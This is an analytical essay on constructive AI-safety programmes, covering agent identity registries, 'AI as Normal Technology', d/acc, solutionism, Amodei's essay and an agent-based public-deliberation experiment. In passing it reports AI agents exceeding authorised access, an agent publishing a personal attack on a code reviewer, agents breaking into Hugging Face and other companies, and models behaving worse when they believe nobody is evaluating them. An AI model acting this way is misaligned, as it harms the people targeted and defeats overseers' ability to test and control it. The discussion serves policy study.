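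Registration is the easiest part of the proposal to imagine. Goertzel pointed out that banks already have to check their customers' identities, and he saw no technical obstacle to doing the same for AI. He expected the difficulty to be political, since American businesses refuse identity documents from some countries. Arbel and colleagues think too few companies would adopt their scheme voluntarily, so the law would have to require it.

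Keeping rivals roughly equal would be harder, because a government would have to prevent any company or country from getting far ahead, and President Trump wants America to be far ahead. Brin's approach also calls for more AI systems, so it would not by itself slow development, although a registry could operate during a slowdown.

Companies have started to give AI agents identities. *RSAC 2026 Starts Today* (2026) reports that Microsoft announced Entra Agent ID in March. It gives a unique identity to agents built with certain tools from Microsoft and its partners, so that employers can manage their access much as they manage employees' accounts. An identity can show who did something without preventing it. The same post describes two incidents in which agents with valid access did things their operators hadn't authorised, and the identity systems couldn't intervene.

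Even that would have helped Scott Shambaugh, whose case Brin cites. Shambaugh rejected code that an AI agent had submitted to a widely used Python library, and the agent, whose owner nobody knew, published a personal attack on him.

There has been less progress on getting rivals to check each other. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested the safety of each other's models and published the results, but they had agreed to this in advance, and neither stood to win a reward for exposing the other.

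Brin published a small trial of his proposal in *Claude answers GPT re ailien minds. And the winner is* (2026), in which Claude criticises ChatGPT's review of his book. Claude called the exercise a small instance of the process Brin recommends. It found that ChatGPT had missed the book's main ideas, and Brin called the critique accurate. But Claude had already seen Brin's notes on the review, which pointed out many of the faults. Claude also complained that ChatGPT hadn't mentioned adversarial testing "in any form", although ChatGPT had written about "competing systems auditing each other". Brin, who was judging the critique and had written the book, didn't object to this overstatement.

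## Other constructive programmes and public deliberation

Brin would rely heavily on rival AI systems to keep AI in check. Other writers who want something more practical than alarm would rely on people, including hospital administrators, vaccine researchers, legislators and the AI companies' own engineers. Much of what they propose could start now, but most of it suits a moderate danger better than an extreme one.

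### Resilience instead of restriction

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out their programme in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed the world over decades while people stayed in charge.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing AI methods from building products and from the slow process of getting organisations to use them. Electric power was available for nearly 40 years before it showed up in productivity figures, because factory owners first had to redesign whole buildings around production lines. Safety also slows adoption. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals, partly because it used a doctor's prescription of antibiotics as a sign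 of sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet spotted the infection. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to try any AI system on minor jobs before trusting it with important ones.

If they are right, most of the danger comes from what people do with AI, and society can prepare for that by building resilience, by which they mean the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They propose that governments fund research on how criminals actually use AI, require reports of failures and protect whistleblowers. Their paper *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, adds security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic biology. These measures would help against attackers whether or not they used AI.

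They reject nonproliferation, which means limiting who can get powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models. They think such limits would delay access only briefly, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. A country that relied on these limits would also be vulnerable as soon as someone leaked a model or found a cheaper way to train one.

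Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is mostly historical. Internet worms once did billions of dollars of damage, and the industry responded with better browsers, faster patches and rewards for reporting flaws, without restricting who could own a computer. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any person have been free to download for years, and defenders have made good use of them. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the early years were painful, with 15-year-olds knocking leading shopping sites offline. But the world was able to recover from those attacks and learn from them, which might not be possible after an attack with an engineered virus.

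*The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, by the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), prompted Narayanan and Kapoor's May essay. Thompson accepts that AI will change the economy slowly but thinks it is abnormally dangerous, because it acquires abilities that its own developers don't foresee. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that an attacker needn't wait for organisations to adopt anything, and that governments have done little of what the two of them recommend. They could point to no concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, where the two camps agree. Interest in resilience has grown since then, at least among analysts. In July the RAND researcher Brian Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argued for putting it at the core of national AI strategy.

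The break-in at Hugging Face that same month does not fit their expectation that an unreliable system would fail in some unimportant setting, where its owner would shut it down and redesign it. OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test, before any customer had trusted them with anything. Resilience would still have helped, since a better-defended company is harder to break into, but slow adoption offered no protection.

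Narayanan and Kapoor don't appear to have changed their minds during the first eight months of 2026. In *At a glance*, they list their main essays up to August. In June they argued that AI hadn't replaced software engineers and wouldn't, and in August that AI agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, an interview with Yascha Mounk, Narayanan called existential threats a valid thing to worry about but still expected change to take decades. A sudden transformation of the economy would refute this forecast. Striking feats such as the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem don't, because the 2025 essay says the forecast holds however fast AI methods improve.

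The most important concession in "AI as Normal Technology" is that some measures that help if AI is normal could make a superintelligence harder to control. Releasing open-weight models is one such measure, because it spreads power among many people and cannot be undone. The paper recommends these measures "for now" and being ready to change course. It also refuses to put a probability on catastrophe.

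It is difficult to hold both positions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an open release does 1 unit of good if AI stays normal and 99 units of harm if it leads to an uncontrollable superintelligence. If *p* is the chance of the second outcome, the release is worthwhile only when:

(1 − *p*) × 1 > *p* × 99, so *p* < 1%

Anyone who recommends the release has in effect judged that *p* is small enough, whether or not they write the number down.

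### Technologies that protect

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "d/acc" in 2023. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised and democratic, and "acc" for acceleration. He asks engineers and funders to speed up technologies that are better for protecting people than for attacking them and don't require trust in a central authority.

*d/acc* (2025) illustrates this with an imaginary epidemic in 2042. Sewage monitoring has already stopped two earlier outbreaks. This time the authorities sequence the virus, and within a day people can update their pocket air testers to detect it. Buildings already filter their air heavily. About 60% of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive, which is enough for each case to cause fewer than one new case on average. The disease dies out in two months without anyone needing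 to know whether it came from a terrorist, an AI or a bat.

Buterin can point to progress on vaccines, privacy tools and Community Notes, which lets users of X add corrections to posts. According to 80,000 Hours, his essay inspired the company Entrepreneur First to launch a programme for start-ups. These examples show that people want to build defensive technologies, but not that they will build them fast enough or that defence will win.

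The objection Buterin found most compelling came from AI safety researchers, who argued that if AI reaches human level in about three years and superintelligence three years later, there won't be time to build the defences, so someone also has to slow down the dangerous work. He answered with two policies. The first is legal liability for harm, including for the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over, which would give them a reason to secure it.

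The second, for use if liability proved too weak, is the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would contain a component that stops them unless three international bodies all sign a permission each week. The signatures would apply to every such chip at once, so nobody could exempt a favourite company. This is cleverer than most proposals for a pause, but each body would hold a veto over the world's AI industry, and a government that controlled one of them could use it for ends unrelated to safety. The component would also have to be in the chips before the emergency.

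In 2025 Buterin still wrote that delaying technology does harm that is hard to overstate. He has since become friendlier to delay. On 8 November 2026 he defended the movement against new data centres, according to Frances's *Crypto Bubble Check* (2026). Because algorithms keep improving, he argued, today's data centres will be able to do within four years what bigger ones could have done in two. Science would be set back by less than those two extra years, since research depends on much besides AI, and the world would gain time to prepare for cyberattacks and biological threats. But the delay would also hold back AI tools for defence, so its benefit depends on how much people can prepare without them.

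Buterin still opposes concentrating power for the sake of safety. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports his criticism of "Plan C", under which safety-minded laboratories would take the lead and then push for a worldwide halt. He thinks this would deepen mistrust even among those laboratories. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that, days later, he replied to Scott Alexander by calling for open access to models and international oversight. His support for open access leaves him with the same problem that Narayanan and Kapoor face.

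### Solutionism

Jason Crawford's 2023 essay for The Roots of Progress, *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, addresses people who like technology and find talk of doom irritating. Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, asks them to stop dismissing the risks and help identify and solve them. He calls this solutionism and contrasts it with complacent optimism and defeatist pessimism.

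Crawford regards safety as one of technology's achievements. The first cars had no seat belts, and many early X-ray technicians had hands amputated because of radiation damage. Engineers learned reliably from such disasters, but only after people had died. During the twentieth century, societies increasingly demanded that drugs, buildings and consumer goods be tested in advance. Crawford thinks this went too far in places, citing nuclear power as his main example, but he wants AI developers to look for dangers early too.

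He also predicts that people who are already worried will look for a solution, and that if nobody offers one that lets AI development continue, they will adopt one that doesn't. Events in the autumn of 2026 give this some support. Sanders proposed a pause within a day of Coxon's resignation. Frances reports that on 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, 28 of which would limit building. A voter may simply have wanted cheaper electricity, but voting against a data centre was one of the few options available to someone worried about AI.

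Solutionism has little substance as a programme. The notes to *Jason Crawford on Progress and Risks from AI* (2023), a podcast interview, list insurance, subsidies and rewards for finding flaws. Insurance can make a company more careful about accidents it expects to survive, but it cannot cover extinction because nobody would be left to pay or collect on the policy.

The more serious problem is that Crawford wants people to identify risks in order to make technology safer, and "not in order to slow or stop progress". Yudkowsky and Soares's call for a halt is therefore excluded before anyone has examined the evidence. Asking for a plan is reasonable, but a plan that lets development continue may not exist yet.

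### Amodei's middle position

Amodei runs one of the companies in the AI race, and he takes extreme danger more seriously than Narayanan, Kapoor or Crawford do. He published a long essay about that danger on 26 January 2026. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026), Fortune's AI editor recommends the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

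Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of about 50 million AIs, each more capable than any Nobel laureate. He thinks they would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if they chose to. But he rejects the claim that training will inevitably make an AI seek power. He has worked with these systems for more than a decade and has seen too many tidy theories about their behaviour fail. His term "doomerism" covers the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls false and self-fulfilling, as well as quasi-religious ways of thinking about AI.

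Amodei proposes four defences against an AI that turns on people. Companies should:

- train a model's character with a written constitution
- examine the computations inside the model for signs of deception
- monitor it in use and publish the problems they find
- accept laws, starting with transparency rules such as those California and New York have passed.

He wants stricter rules if stronger evidence emerges. Until then, he thinks they would waste effort, provoke a backlash and burden people who may turn out to be right that the danger is small.

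The first of the four defences has the best evidence. In Anthropic's experiments, documents about Claude's constitution made models misbehave less. Amodei set the company a goal of training Claude during 2026 to almost never go against the spirit of the constitution. That goal looks ambitious given the break-ins by Claude that Anthropic disclosed in July.

Amodei himself raises the strongest objection to waiting for evidence, which is that models can recognise tests. When Anthropic's researchers altered a model's internal beliefs so that it thought nobody was evaluating it, it behaved worse. A dangerous model might therefore produce reassuring results until it no longer had to, concealing the evidence he wants to wait for before tightening the rules.

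His account of the backlash is also doubtful. He thinks sensational voices in 2023 and 2024 made a backlash inevitable and turned AI risk into a partisan issue. American conservatives were about as worried in 2026 as in 2023, so there is little sign that those voices put off the public. The mood in government did change, but a new president with his own reasons to favour the industry had taken office.

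By September Amodei was calling on the whole industry to slow down. This is a much bigger request than transparency, but AI agents had broken into real companies in the meantime, so it fits his rule that stronger evidence justifies stronger measures. Critics doubted him both times. Quartz described the January essay as a warning "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital". Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, called the September proposal "dubious".

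### Asking the public

A chief executive, a cryptocurrency founder, two computer scientists and a writer drew up these programmes, but the results would affect everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor say a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. One way to find out which beliefs people reject is to give a group of people the arguments and time to discuss them.

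A citizens' assembly does this with people chosen by lot to resemble the population. They hear from experts, talk for several days and make recommendations. The best-known success was on abortion, not AI. An Irish assembly recommended in 2017 that the country legalise it, and voters agreed by about two to one the next year. Belgium brought together 60 randomly selected people to discuss AI in 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union. Their recommendations were advisory, and by then the union had already agreed its AI Act.

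The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, has used quicker online methods. It has asked people in dozens of countries about AI through its Global Dialogues. In 2023 it and Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. Anthropic later chose one principle from the project, about respect for disability rights, to add to the constitution of Claude 3, so the public had a small influence on a real product.

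In November 2026 Anthis, Burke and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tried to involve more people than any assembly could. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), they had an AI agent interview each participant and then argue on that person's behalf. They recruited Americans through the survey company Prolific, with quotas for age, gender, ethnicity and politics. Of the 814 who finished, they excluded 68 for failing an attention check, leaving 746.

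Each participant had to recommend how to divide a budget among four priorities on an AI safety topic. For privacy, the choices were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data. Everyone went through three processes in random order, each on a different randomly chosen topic:

1. In direct discussion, the participant debated with four AI agents playing other members of the public.
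2. In the second process, an agent interviewed the participant and took her place in the debate.
3. In the last, a single AI system interviewed her and wrote the budget by itself, drawing also on four mock interviews.

In the first two, another AI system redrafted the group's budget as the debate went on, and its last draft became the recommendation. On a ten-point scale, participants rated direct discussion 7.6, representation by an agent 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. Anthis and colleagues stress that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, but that figure comes from a separate questionnaire. On the ten-point scale, agents closed only a little over half of the gap.

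The experiment changed no decisions, because the budgets were hypothetical and no government or company had agreed to follow them. Participants also did not deliberate with other people. Even in the "direct" discussion, each person talked with four machines. When asked to compare representation by an agent with a discussion among people, participants split evenly. The experiment measured whether people liked the process and thought it fair, but could not show whether their recommendations were sensible.

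It did show how such a system could go wrong. In 5,947 further debates, agents represented simulated people, and the researchers measured how close each person's preferred budget was to the group's:

similarity = 100 − half the sum of the differences

If someone wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settled on 25 for each priority, the differences would be 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40, so the similarity would be 80. Agents pulled the result closer to their person's wishes when instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Agents that spoke later or were based on Claude also had more influence. A citizen who learned this could tell her agent to be long-winded and stubborn, and people whose agents had no such instructions would lose out. One participant in the human study already felt that the others had "steamrolled" his agent.

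The researchers chose budgets because agents had agreed too easily in an earlier version. They had asked the agents to write a policy on swarms of AI agents, and in 1,000 debates the agents agreed at the first opportunity. Some drafts were interesting, including one that protected AI agents who report other agents, much as Brin's scheme would reward them. But the simulated citizens accepted almost any reasonable-sounding text. Real committees do the same, and their agreement is only tested when some people stand to lose from the choice.

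### When a constructive tone reassures

Critics of these programmes fear that a calm, practical tone will lead people to think there is little to worry about. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. If so, readers will probably remember its comforting claims better than the rest, although those claims may still be correct.

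The word "normal" makes this worse. A reviewer on the legal site Jotwell praises the label as a catchphrase but predicts that people will misinterpret it. The reviewer adds that Narayanan and Kapoor's case against drastic intervention doesn't extend to laws on AI's current harms, such as deepfakes and lost jobs, which a hurried reader could easily miss. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had to explain that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. Some people worried about present harms also dislike the label. Watters (2026) rejected it in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education.

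Others can also use a moderate's caution for their own purposes. An article in Lawfare that criticises state and federal AI bills quotes Amodei's advice to acknowledge uncertainty, although Amodei supports several such laws. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* calls for government standards and independent testing but dismisses extinction as a "terrifying fantasy". A reader could agree with all its practical suggestions and end up less prepared for the worst case.

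The second part of the objection would hold even if nobody misunderstood anything. Secure hospitals and air filters would limit what a criminal with an AI could do, but a superintelligence that wanted people gone could presumably look for something the defences didn't cover. Similarly, a two-metre flood wall is well worth having against a flood of one and a half metres but nearly worthless against one of five, and it may do harm if people build houses behind it because they feel safe. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about the AI companies. As he describes it, even a thoughtful proposal by the researcher Boaz Barak amounts to improving today's safety methods step by step and hoping for the best.

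Defenders of constructive programmes can reply that people act more readily on a specific task than on a general fear. A hospital manager, for example, can test her systems this month but can do nothing about superintelligence in that time. Research on fear gives this reply some support, because frightening messages are more effective when they include assurance that the recommended action works, and when the action is a single step.

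Hope does not necessarily make people complacent either. In Roniger's experiment, people who read the hopeful article supported a federal regulator at least as strongly as those who read the fearful one, but the hopeful article started from the danger. When Battiston and colleagues showed people optimistic statements about AI's economic effects, fewer were willing to sign a petition. The risk of false reassurance therefore seems to come mostly from leaving out the danger, and a speaker can include it while keeping a practical tone.

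This reply answers the first part of the objection much better than the second. People may readily carry out a task that is too small for the danger and then feel they have dealt with the problem. A specific task can also go undone, as Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about the federal government shows. Still, many of the measures they propose, such as reporting failures and protecting whistleblowers, would be useful however bad the risk turned out to be, and someone who expects extinction has no reason to oppose them.

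A moderate programme can cope with an extreme risk only if it can become drastic in time. Three of the four partly provide for this. Narayanan and Kapoor would change course if AI's trajectory changed, Amodei would accept much stronger rules given evidence of imminent danger, and Buterin would use his pause when warning signs appeared. None of them specifies what would be enough to trigger the shift. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* predicts that policymakers will have to act under uncertainty whichever view of AI is right, and after an alarming incident every company will have a reason to argue that it wasn't serious enough to justify drastic measures. A government could settle part of this beforehand. For example, it could adopt a rule that if an AI system escapes from a test and breaks into another organisation, its developer must stop training more capable models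 until outside inspectors agree that training can resume.
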